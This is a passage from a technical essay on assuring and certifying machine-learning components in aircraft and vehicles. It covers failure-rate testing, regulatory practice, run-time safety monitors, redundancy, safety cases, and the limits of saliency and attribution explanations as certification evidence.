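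Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent but replies that the assumption of independence serves only to set the requirements. Developers still have to verify those requirements with realistic sequences, including the first requirement, which limits failures per taxi operation. That answers the objection, but it means that meeting the easy 10 per cent target is not enough. The team also has to measure the rate of 2 in 10,000 directly, which would take about 15,000 taxi operations past a sign without a failure. This is practical for a minor hazard. Pai's figures are also too optimistic, as Pai says, because they leave out false alarms.

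### Certifying a model from its outputs alone

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a way for testers to certify a model without access to its internals. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the model's failure rate and compare it with the acceptable probability.

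The tool takes one input, makes many randomly disturbed copies, and records how strongly the model favours the leading wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after rescaling, a standard formula gives the probability that the model will give a wrong answer for a disturbed copy. A companion tool averages the results over many inputs of one category, using only inputs that the model already gets right, so the average describes how stable the correct answers are.

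The formula can estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear among the copies. But it assumes the bell curve holds in the far tail, where there are few scores to check it against, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that some models' scores don't follow a bell curve. In a comparison on small collision avoidance networks, the estimates came within 1 per cent of the exact probabilities. If that means one percentage point, an error of that size would be fifty times the braking system's limit.

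### Medicine's experience with unexplained treatments

Doctors have relied on measured results for much longer than aviation regulators have. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends the practice in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. Theories about why a treatment should work have also often been wrong. London argues that when causal knowledge is this patchy, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy. He would restrict each machine learning system to the specific task it has been validated for.

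Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in 2015 that shows why the restriction matters. A model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more intensively. A model that used it could predict deaths accurately and still be dangerous for deciding whom to send home. London's rule would forbid using the model for that decision, since nobody had validated that use. However, the researchers discovered the danger because the model consisted of readable rules. They had also trained a more accurate neural network, but decided against using it on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned.

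The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works largely as London recommends. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites, with targets fixed in advance. It detected 87.2 per cent of people with the disease, against a target of 85, and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it, against a target of 82.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 81.8 to 91.2, so the true rate could be below the target.

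The FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025. Most reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which does not require a calculation from hazard to error rate like Pai's. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended testing on data independent of the training data, reporting results for relevant groups of patients, and telling users about a device's performance and known limitations. The FDA also lets makers retrain a model without a new submission if the changes stay within the limits of a plan agreed in advance, whereas the FAA wants safety assurance for every new version.

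The FDA also reviews software documentation and risk management, so certification does not rest on outcomes alone. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. If doctors cannot review that basis, the software is more likely to need FDA review, where measured performance partly makes up for the missing explanation.

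The measurements have often been weaker than London's argument requires. Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed 130 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2020, and found that 126 had undergone only retrospective studies, which use previously collected data. Of the 130 devices, 93 had no publicly reported testing at more than one site.

Medicine is also an imperfect precedent for aviation because it tolerates much higher error rates than are acceptable in the aircraft functions that most need assurance. IDx-DR misses about one in eight patients who have the disease, which may still be far better than no screening. Patients can return for another test, and a trial of a few hundred people can measure an error rate of that size.

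### Rare cases and changed conditions

Averages can hide failures on a small group, as with the pedestrian detector that missed everyone in a wheelchair. To address this, the FAA requires good performance for each group. Its roadmap gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnicities than for others. The designer must show that the system performs its function for all pilots.

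Setting a limit for each group is an improvement, but it multiplies the testing needed. If the braking system had to meet Pai's target separately in ten combinations of weather and light, the general bound would require 263,930 images instead of 26,393. These limits also protect only the groups that someone has thought to specify.

The FAA recognises that engineers may be unable to identify a learned system's anomalous behaviour in advance, and suggests extensive stress testing of the model, the system and the whole aircraft. Because stress tests concentrate on difficult conditions, they should expose more failures per test than ordinary operation would, but their results do not show how often the model will fail in service. An applicant therefore also needs tests that represent ordinary operation, and neither kind covers conditions left out of the tests. Julian (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety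 for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, similarly objects that simulation can evaluate only a finite number of encounters, and uses mathematical proof instead.

Measurements can also go out of date. Pai's miss rate is constant only while the mix of images stays the same, and that mix changes when an airport changes its lighting or repaints its signs. On the panel that Evans reports, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi developer Joby Aviation said it is hard but manageable to prove that training data represent all the relevant weather, lighting and geometry. Wes Ryan, who moderated the panel and had spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA, was more demanding and said the challenge is proving predictability rather than performance.

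The FAA would deal with later changes through its normal programme for monitoring aircraft in service. That is reasonable for the Collins function, where operators can learn from a run of poor altitude recommendations and the manufacturer can correct the model. With a level A function, an accident could be the first sign that conditions had changed.

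## Limiting reliance on the model and arguing its safety openly

An error in a learned model does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. Engineers might therefore use a model that nobody can explain, provided that other equipment limits the damage and someone states openly why the remaining risk is acceptable. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make the general case for this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Traditional assurance requires a thorough understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would place as little trust as possible in the learned part and guard it with simpler components, some of them conventional and highly assured, rather than try to make the model itself trustworthy.

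### Where level D does not look

Engineers from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center have tried to fit neural networks into the existing rules, beginning at level D. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements in DO-178C's chain of documents, the place that the ML model description takes in learning assurance. Programmers can write code from the network because it consists of simple arithmetic operations, although they may need some extra written requirements, such as for a library of matrix operations. Training takes place before software development formally starts, and the programmers receive the finished network. Aviation engineers already do much the same with control algorithms drawn in design tools.

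The code traces to the network, but the network still does not trace to the written requirements above it. DO-178C requires that link only at level C and above, so its absence does not prevent compliance at level D. Level D relies on tests against the high-level requirements, which engineers can run on a network as easily as on ordinary code.

Dmitriev and colleagues would not store the weights as a parameter data item, because DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, which the team considers impossible for a large network. Valot and colleagues did put the weights of their helicopter estimator in such a file, so the two teams evidently disagree about how much verification the rule requires.

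### One network, three levels

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried the workflow on a hypothetical product, the Runway Sign Classifier, which finds airport signs in pictures from a forward-facing camera. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* describes three uses for the same network. If it only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, level D is enough. If it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, it needs level C. If it helps to steer an aircraft with no pilot, it needs level B or A. The level depends on what the aircraft does with the network's output, not on how well anyone understands the network.

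For the level D version, the team worked through these steps:

1. **Requirements.** They wrote the requirements in ordinary text. The network had to find signs between 10 and 30 pixels tall in a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, within a tenth of a second, and with a precision above 95 per cent.
2. **Data.** A script moved a virtual camera around four airports in a flight simulator and labelled the pictures automatically. The final set had 500 images, with 275 for training, 75 for validation and 150 for testing. The team added about 50 frames of real signs, mostly from cockpit videos on YouTube.
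3. **Tracing.** Reviewers checked the training images against the written requirements. The team sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they covered.
4. **Testing.** The network had to pass on normal pictures and on abnormal ones, such as dark scenes and objects with writing that were not signs. Its precision on the combined real and simulated images was above 99 per cent.

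The last figure is weaker than it looks. The team defined precision as the share of real signs that the network found, which most researchers call recall. Reporting signs where there were none would therefore lower the network's score only on the abnormal pictures. The team also studied failures on the test set, corrected the data and retrained until the network passed, so the test set helped to shape the model. These weaknesses may be tolerable in a convenience that a pilot can ignore, but they would matter much more if the network could apply the brakes.

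### Adding a second network to reach level C

For the braking version, *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues) adds a second network and a monitor that compares the two. Aviation normally allows lower assurance levels for independent components that back each other up, so each network needs only level D while the system as a whole meets level C. EASA's current guidance does not allow such reductions inside an ML constituent, so this argument would not satisfy it.

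The team tried to make the two networks fail differently. One is a 19-layer network built in MATLAB that finds signs in a single pass, and the other is a 50-layer network built in Python that first proposes likely locations and then classifies them. Different people developed the networks, using training images from different flight simulators.

Each network outputs the type of sign and a box around it. The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if the types match and the boxes overlap enough. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1. The minimum is 0.32, which two boxes of equal size reach when they share just under half their area.

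The team chose 0.32 so that the monitor would let through at least 95 per cent of outputs. That makes the system useful, but the team would have to measure how often both networks make the same mistake to establish how often a wrong answer gets through. The published mean (0.66) and standard deviation (0.54) of the overlap also cannot both be correct, because scores between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.47.

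Level C added 23 objectives to the analysis. Dmitriev and colleagues report that they met 14 directly and four by testing the network on an ordinary computer instead of the target hardware. They justify the remaining five by the architecture. Those five include tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, identifying derived requirements, and covering the program's statements with tests. Both networks are still untraceable, but the architecture gives reason to expect that a fault in one will seldom reach the brakes. This is a different kind of evidence from what the objectives describe.

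The project also shows that some tracing is still possible and useful. A tool links each picture to the data requirements it meets, such as the airport, weather and distance. The listed data requirements specify pictures taken from 10 to 16 metres away, but the system requirements, which the team reused from the level D study, cover signs up to 75 metres away. A reviewer can find that mismatch by comparing two documents, without understanding the model's weights.

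### A monitor with a conventional fallback

The sign monitor can only withhold an answer and leave the pilot to read the sign. Other designs switch control to a simpler system. The FAA's June 2026 report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, includes two related strategies for reducing risk. Run-time assurance checks the system while it operates, and contingency management determines the response when something goes wrong.

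ASTM International's standard F3269-21 describes the basic arrangement. A complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the system. A safety monitor watches that function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function stops working correctly or drives the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function.

The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose that a network steers a taxiing aircraft, which must stay within 8 metres of the centreline. The aircraft could drift sideways at up to 1 metre per second. The monitor takes half a second to react, and the brakes take 3 seconds to stop the aircraft. If engineers assume pessimistically that the drift continues at full speed until the aircraft stops, the monitor must act at

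8 − 1 × (0.5 + 3) = 4.5 metres.

Every number in that calculation can be traced to a requirement, and a reviewer can check the few lines of code that apply it. Borg and colleagues proposed such a "safety cage" as an end point for trace links. The trace shows that the aircraft should stay on the pavement, but not that the network steers well, and a network that steers poorly would keep triggering the brakes.

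Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a demonstration with deliberately poor networks. Engineers trained one only on morning pictures and ran it in the afternoon. A monitor predicted how far the aircraft would stray from its line and slowed or stopped the aircraft to keep it safe. The design used several different monitors because any one may be unavailable, and it was meant to avoid stopping the aircraft while at least one still worked.

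Aircraft can rarely stop in flight, so the fallback needs more choices. Ancel et al. (2022) describe an on-board system that works independently of a drone's autopilot. It assesses several kinds of hazard at once, predicts when the aircraft will break a safety limit, chooses from the available responses, and changes the autopilot's mode if necessary. It also reports to the remote pilot what it has observed and done. NASA's *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* examines run-time assurance as an alternative to today's development assurance, using the combined flight and engine controls of a hypothetical vertical take-off aircraft. Some development assurance would still be needed to show that the monitor and fallback are correct.

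### Writing the doubt into the argument

An assurance case can set out why the whole arrangement is safe and where that reasoning is weak. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. They define a claim as an assertion about a property of the system, and evidence as the facts that support it. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence justifies the claim. A defeater is a reason the claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater only gives a reason to doubt it.

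Experts at the project's workshops listed defeaters, including the doubt that traceability of requirements to machine learning is unclear. The templates attach it to the claim that the requirements are well defined. It also threatens the later claim that the model meets them. An invented case for the pedestrian detector shows how it works:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector finds at least 99 per cent of pedestrians in the stated conditions |
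| Evidence | It found 9,950 of 10,000 pedestrians in test pictures |
| Supporting claim | The test pictures represent the roads where the car will drive |
| Defeater | Traceability of requirements to ML is unclear, so nobody knows what the detector responds to |
| Evidence that reduces the doubt | Separate tests for children, wheelchair users and people away from crossings; a requirement that excludes night driving; a repeat of every test after retraining |
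| What remains | People and scenes unlike any in the tests |

The separate tests partly replace the missing link. If the detector has learned to look for zebra stripes, it will probably do badly on people away from crossings. If it finds only 80 per cent of them, the developers have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim is false, rather than a general doubt. If it finds 99 per cent, it is less likely to be relying on the stripes, though it may still be relying on another misleading cue.

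Narrowing the requirement removes cases in which the developers cannot support the claim, but it does not improve the detector. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such changes reduce what the system can do, and that developers must explain the limits to its users and to those responsible for its risks. Developers must repeat every test after retraining because nobody can tell which requirements a changed weight affects.

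They acknowledge that developers can trace requirements to training data and test cases but cannot show that the model meets a requirement in every case. The evidence makes the defeater less important but does not remove it. Someone still has to judge when the doubt is small enough, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that methods for calculating confidence are a research topic.

### Two frameworks and the traces they keep

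The Overarching Properties give an assurance case three fixed conclusions: intent, correctness and innocuity. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply them to a system that keeps an aircraft lined up with the runway after touchdown. Three cameras feed three units, each with a network and a filter that blocks unfamiliar inputs. Each network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the flight management computer compares the results.

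Their argument for intent depends on correct and complete requirements, and on training data that suit the foreseeable operating conditions. Their argument for correctness depends on the training process and on tests with separate data. Both arguments still need links from requirements to data and results. One low-level requirement, for instance, is that the training data include all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the model's output. This is a derived requirement because it does not come from a higher-level one. The team wrote it to address a failure they had identified in their safety assessment.

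Innocuity, the property that any part not called for by the requirements does no unacceptable harm, is the hardest to show. Engineers find such parts in ordinary code by tracing the code to its requirements, but Paul and colleagues accept that this is often impossible for a network. They argue instead that the safety assessment identifies every way the component could contribute to harm, and that a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output addresses each one. If so, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

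That inference is valid, but it depends on a complete list of failures, and the team concedes in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems. The argument traces each known hazard to a safeguard, rather than tracing from each part of the network, so it cannot account for a hazard that nobody has listed. The team also leaves other questions open, including how to calculate a network's probability of failure and how to detect its failures reliably in operation.

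AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives developers reusable patterns for a safety argument and a process for producing the evidence (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, 2021). Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency-braking component and counts 34 items of evidence that the process produces.

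As *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out, AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. For example, a system requirement not to hit pedestrians might become a minimum detection rate within 50 metres and a limit on how far rain may reduce it. Developers need to trace the hazard to those figures, the figures to the data, and the test results back to the figures, but they don't need to trace anything to individual weights. However, if someone derives the wrong detection rate from the hazard, the car can be unsafe even when all the later evidence is in order.

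### When the monitor needs the same eyes

A monitor can check a taxiing aircraft's position without a camera if it has another source of position data, such as satellite navigation. Monitoring a pedestrian detector is harder. To catch a pedestrian the network has missed, the monitor must detect that person itself, so it may need machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this limit in their 2024 paper and look for ways to reduce the trust placed in the monitor's machine learning, such as using several different methods.

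Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe a monitor that works well until its inputs contain too little information. Their system identifies the colour of an LED from the voltages measured at different currents, so that an aircraft can assign each light to a task. The version for emergency lighting is level A. The classifier recognised every familiar LED but misclassified every motor and empty socket, usually with complete confidence. The team therefore added a second network that compresses each measurement and tries to reconstruct it. Unfamiliar measurements produce large reconstruction errors, which allowed this monitor to detect the motors and empty sockets.

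The monitor did not catch an unfamiliar type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one. It had the same measurements as the classifier, none of which showed that the light was green, so a colour sensor would have helped but a better network would not. Luettig and colleagues record several related defeaters in their case for the emergency lights. For instance, they cannot show that they have thought of every device someone might plug in, or that they have tested enough.

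The best reply is to give the monitor an easier task than the model's. A car's monitor need not recognise a pedestrian if it brakes for any solid object, which radar and conventional code can detect. However, the protection this gives depends on the car's speed. Suppose the radar reliably detects obstacles within 10 metres, the monitor reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the car slows by 7 metres per second every second. From 30 kilometres per hour the car stops in about 7 metres, but from 50 it needs about 17. The monitor would therefore justify using the model only at the lower speed. It would also stop the car for harmless objects that return a strong radar echo.

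### When two models fail together

Redundancy helps only if the models seldom fail on the same input. Suppose each sign network misreads one sign in 100. If their errors are independent, both misread one sign in 10,000. If one in ten of the signs that the first network misreads is so faded that the second misreads it too, both fail on about one sign in 1,000. Comparing their outputs catches these shared failures only if the two wrong answers differ.

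Even in conventional software, programs written separately can't be assumed to fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people or small teams wrote programs to the same specification without working together. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder to handle no matter who writes the program.

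The sign networks have different designs, but both learned from simulated images, and the data requirements name the same three airports. A kind of glare that neither simulator reproduces might cause both networks to fail. In the runway alignment study, the network's error measure was about 16 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in other conditions. If all three units use that network, they are all least reliable at the same time.

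The flight management computer must announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This safeguard has a gap too, because two units that agree on the same wrong position would not trigger it. An announcement is also of little use in the version with no human to take over, and the requirement specifies no fallback for that case.

Supporters of redundancy can partly answer this objection by using different kinds of sensor, such as cameras and satellite navigation, and by measuring joint failures instead of assuming independence. However, very rare joint failures take too long to observe. The case for relying on system architecture is therefore strong for functions with a safe fallback and moderate consequences of failure, but much weaker for landing an aircraft without a pilot.

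### Persuasive arguments and sound ones

People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for supporting evidence and stop when the document seems convincing. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that many people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

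In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose more rigour as the remedy. They want the steps of an argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. A good test score does not imply that a detector will perform well on the road, so the developers must add premises to make that step deductive, for example that the tests represent the road and that the score allows for chance. Because these premises also need evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their approach can require more of it.

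This exposes weak steps, but it cannot make the premises true. The innocuity argument for the runway system is already close to deductive, and its weakness is the premise that someone has identified every failure. A reviewer who knows that can concentrate on the list of failures. Actively looking for defeaters helps for the same reason, especially if the people who look have no stake in approval.

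DO-178C's fixed objectives leave less room for clever writing, so a critic might still prefer them. But those objectives also rest on an argument, and Holloway and Graydon found that the standard mostly leaves out the reasons. Fixed objectives have been used in service for decades, which partly makes up for that omission. A new argument for a neural network has no such record, so it has to depend more on its stated reasons.

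### Safety cases in the rules for automated driving

This approach is already more common for road vehicles than for aircraft. Bloomfield and colleagues cite UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, as a leading example of standards that set outcomes and call for a structured case. UL 4600 centres the assessment on the safety case. It lists topics and pitfalls that the case must address but leaves the design and the acceptable level of performance largely to the developer. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

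The United Nations rules carry more legal weight. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN Economic Commission for Europe's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that manufacturers must provide structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and this amounts to requiring a safety case.

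Besides the safety case, Xinhua lists audited safety management, credible testing, a data recorder, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service. A manufacturer with a persuasive but mistaken argument would still face audits and tests, and later its own service data. The listed demands do not include a trace from requirements to a model's parameters. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), so authorities have yet to show how closely they will question the arguments they receive.

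## Whether explanations of a neural network count as evidence

Suppose a developer shows an assessor a photograph in which red marks the pixels that led a network to report a pedestrian, all of them on the person and none on the zebra crossing. Rudin distrusts explanations made after the fact, the FAA would prefer measurements, and EASA would use the picture only to supplement evidence about data and training. Someone writing an assurance case could cite it for any claim it supports. To choose between these positions, an assessor needs to know what such a picture establishes, which researchers have been testing since about 2018.

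### What an assessor would need

Delseny and colleagues say that people understand a system when they can work out how it will behave without running it. A reviewer can meet this demanding standard for a dozen lines of landing-gear code. An explanation that supports a certification claim has to let a reviewer do the same for a neural network, at least for the behaviour the claim covers.

To count as evidence, an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network computed and not just what a person would find plausible. It must also be complete enough to rule out other behaviour. If a detector uses both the outline of a person and the stripes on the road, an explanation that mentions only the outline is true but does not rule out that the detector also uses the stripes. Finally, the explanation must be stable. If two almost identical pictures get the same answer but very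 different explanations, the assessor cannot apply a conclusion about one picture to the other.

An explanation of a neural network is hard to make both complete and readable, because the only complete description developers always have is the network's list of weights. Its faithfulness is also hard to check because, as Tambon and colleagues point out, nobody has the true explanation to compare it with. Delseny and colleagues concluded in 2021 that engineers still lacked concrete methods for showing that an explanation of a learned model is correct.

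### Explaining one decision at a time

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. It explains a single decision by fitting a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the network's behaviour nearby. The software makes many altered copies z of an input x, runs the network f on each, and chooses the simple model g that minimises

infidelity = E[(f(z) − g(z))²], averaged over copies z from a chosen neighbourhood of x.

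The simple model is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation. For a photograph, the software greys out patches, and a large weight means that the patch matters to the prediction.

The two-unit network from earlier, max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 1), shows that an explanation with low infidelity near one input can be wrong elsewhere. Close to x = 0.5 the output equals the input, so a line with a slope of 1 fits perfectly and the infidelity is zero. The explanation is "the output rises with the input", which is faithful there but does not show that the output falls to −3 at x = 5. If the copies are spread evenly from −2 to 3 instead, the best line slopes slightly downwards. Its infidelity is about 0.18, almost as large as the variance of the outputs themselves, so anyone who checked would reject it. However, Tambon and colleagues note that when several surrogates fit well, their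 errors do not show which is the most meaningful, because each method uses a different neighbourhood.

The altered copies can also mislead. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used race to judge real records but switched to a harmless rule when they detected LIME's artificial ones, so LIME's explanations mostly showed the harmless rule. An aircraft maker is unlikely to cheat like this, but a network may react oddly to greyed-out pictures even if nobody designed it to.

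The red pixels in the opening example form a saliency map. One way to make such a map is to search for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the network's score high, or the smallest set whose removal makes the score drop sharply. Tambon and colleagues warn that this search closely resembles the search for adversarial inputs, which contain tiny changes chosen to fool a network. The map may therefore highlight pixels that affect the score through a quirk of the network and correspond to nothing meaningful in the scene. Another common method, Grad-CAM, produces a coarse heat map from the network's later layers.

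A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the network's output. For example, it might say that a detector would have missed a person without the stripes on the road. Engineers can check this by editing out the stripes and running the network again, which makes counterfactuals the easiest kind of explanation to verify. However, each one applies to only one picture, and for images the smallest change that alters the output is often faint noise that means nothing to people.

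### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Julius Adebayo and colleagues published the best-known test of saliency maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in 2018. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This ruins the classifier, so its saliency maps should change too. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, two other popular methods, hardly changed when only the upper layers were random.

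In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet some methods still drew clear outlines of the object. A simple edge detector draws similar outlines without using the network. The developer's red pedestrian could therefore look convincing simply because the person has clear edges.

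These tests can rule out a method, but passing them is poor grounds for accepting one. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative, noisy maps can score very well on the test that uses random weights.

Researchers have also tried to measure faithfulness directly. Tambon and colleagues describe a test that blanks out pixels in order of supposed importance and records how fast the network's score falls. Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) use similar perturbation tests to check explanations they derive from the attention mechanism of a three-dimensional object detector for cars. The objection to blanking is that the altered images look like nothing the network was trained on, so the score may fall for that reason alone.

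Sara Hooker and colleagues answered the objection in 2019 by retraining the network on the damaged pictures. If a method finds the important pixels, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing pixels at random. With a random 90 per cent of pixels removed, the retrained network still classified about 64 per cent of photographs correctly, compared with 77 per cent for intact ones. For several widely used methods, removing the pixels they ranked as important did no more harm than random removal. Because retraining produces a different network, however, this result is evidence about a method in general and does not show whether a particular map of a particular model is correct.

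### Disagreement, and a proof about its source

Different methods often explain the same decision differently. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues (2022) found this when they compared six methods on four datasets of criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. Their measures included how many of the most important features two methods shared and whether the methods ranked them in the same order. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements at work, and people tended to resolve them with rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method. An applicant for certification could likewise, without being dishonest, send the certifier whichever explanation looked most sensible.

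Saliency maps can also be unstable. In 2019 Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou made changes to photographs that were too small to see. The network's answer stayed the same, but the map highlighted different parts of the picture. They designed the changes to alter the map, so ordinary noise would usually have less effect.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues, shows that part of the problem with explanations is mathematical. Popular methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients give each input feature a score, and the scores must add up to the difference between the network's output and its output for a reference input. The methods are also linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any method with both properties and any sufficiently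 flexible type of model, the scores can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output responds when a feature changes.

The two-unit network is again an example. It outputs 0 at the reference input, x = 0, and 0.5 at both x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. Because the network has only one input, that input must get a score of +0.5 in both cases. But raising the input slightly raises the output at x = 0.5 and lowers it at x = 1.5, so an assessor who has only the scores cannot tell which effect a small increase would have.

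Despite the theorem, the scores are perfectly informative for some models, but a certifier can't tell whether a given model is one of them without knowing more about it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To test whether stripes affect a detector, for example, adding and removing stripes in a thousand pictures is better than producing a thousand saliency maps.

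### The detector that attended to pedestrians

Explanations have been more useful to developers for finding faults. *How to Improve Object Detection in a Driver Assistance System* (2019) describes a network that finds charging posts for electric buses. When the network missed the post, its developers used saliency maps to see which parts of the picture it had responded to. Tambon and colleagues recount that much of its response was to pedestrians in the background. The developers then added training pictures with pedestrians but no charging post.

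The maps did not have to be reliable for this to work, because the team used them to guess at a cause and choose new data, and ordinary tests could then show whether detection had improved. If the maps had been wrong, the team would have wasted some time. In certification, a wrong explanation is far more harmful because it can lead an assessor to believe that a fault is absent.

A small experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that explanations can help people recognize a flawed classifier. They deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

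But snow is easy to notice, and the experimenters had planted it. Adebayo and colleagues ran a harder test in 2022. They trained networks that demonstrably relied on a false cue, then checked whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective when the cue was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some saliency methods also suggested reliance on a false cue in networks that did not use it. The failure to reveal unknown cues is the most damaging result for certification, because unintended behaviour is often something nobody has thought of.

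Developers can still automate the search for false cues they know about. *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (2021) uses heat maps on a model trained for a pedestrian underpass and proposes a development step that would detect when a newly trained model responds to invalid parts of test images. Someone has to decide in advance which pixels are invalid, and the check is reliable only to the extent that the heat map accurately shows which pixels influenced the model's output.

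### From pixels to concepts

A map shows where a network responded but not what it responded to. Red on a pedestrian's legs could mean that the network recognised legs, or dark trousers. Concept-based methods try to identify which feature mattered. Been Kim and colleagues published one such method in 2018. To test whether stripes influence a pedestrian detector, engineers collect pictures with and without stripes, run the network on them, and record the activations of one layer, which are the numbers its units produce for each picture. They then find the direction v in those activations that best separates the two groups. For each pedestrian picture, they calculate whether a small push in direction v would raise the pedestrian score. If v raises the score in far more pictures than randomly chosen directions do, stripes influence the detector. The method can only test for cues that someone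 has already named.

Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious. Researchers try to identify a network's internal parts and work out how they combine to produce its behaviour. Single units are usually a poor place to start because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network, therefore rewrites the activations x as

x ≈ Dz

where each column of D is a direction and z contains mostly zeros. The hope is that each direction will correspond to one recognisable concept. *BlueGlass* (2025) reports finding such concepts in Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes its instructions in words. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that a cleanly separated signal still may not match any human concept. It recommends checking each match by changing the signal and observing the effect.

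### Linking a requirement to something inside the network

Three projects have come close to the link from requirement to network that Borg and colleagues had asked about in 2017.

In the earliest study, *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel and colleagues designed a pedestrian detector so that its internal representation has a structure they chose in advance. They broke the requirements into smaller ones, including some for that internal representation, and traced the code and other development products to them. Their evidence that the trained detector meets the internal requirements was qualitative, so a certifier could trace those requirements but would have little quantitative evidence that the detector meets them.

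Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, work on networks that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. These networks propose many paths and predict several scores for each, including scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. The researchers put a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring stage, named the concepts by looking at the scenes that activate them most, and measured how much each concept affects each score. For concept i and score h, the effect is

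effect = E[ |f_h(z) − f_h(z with concept i set to its average value)| ]

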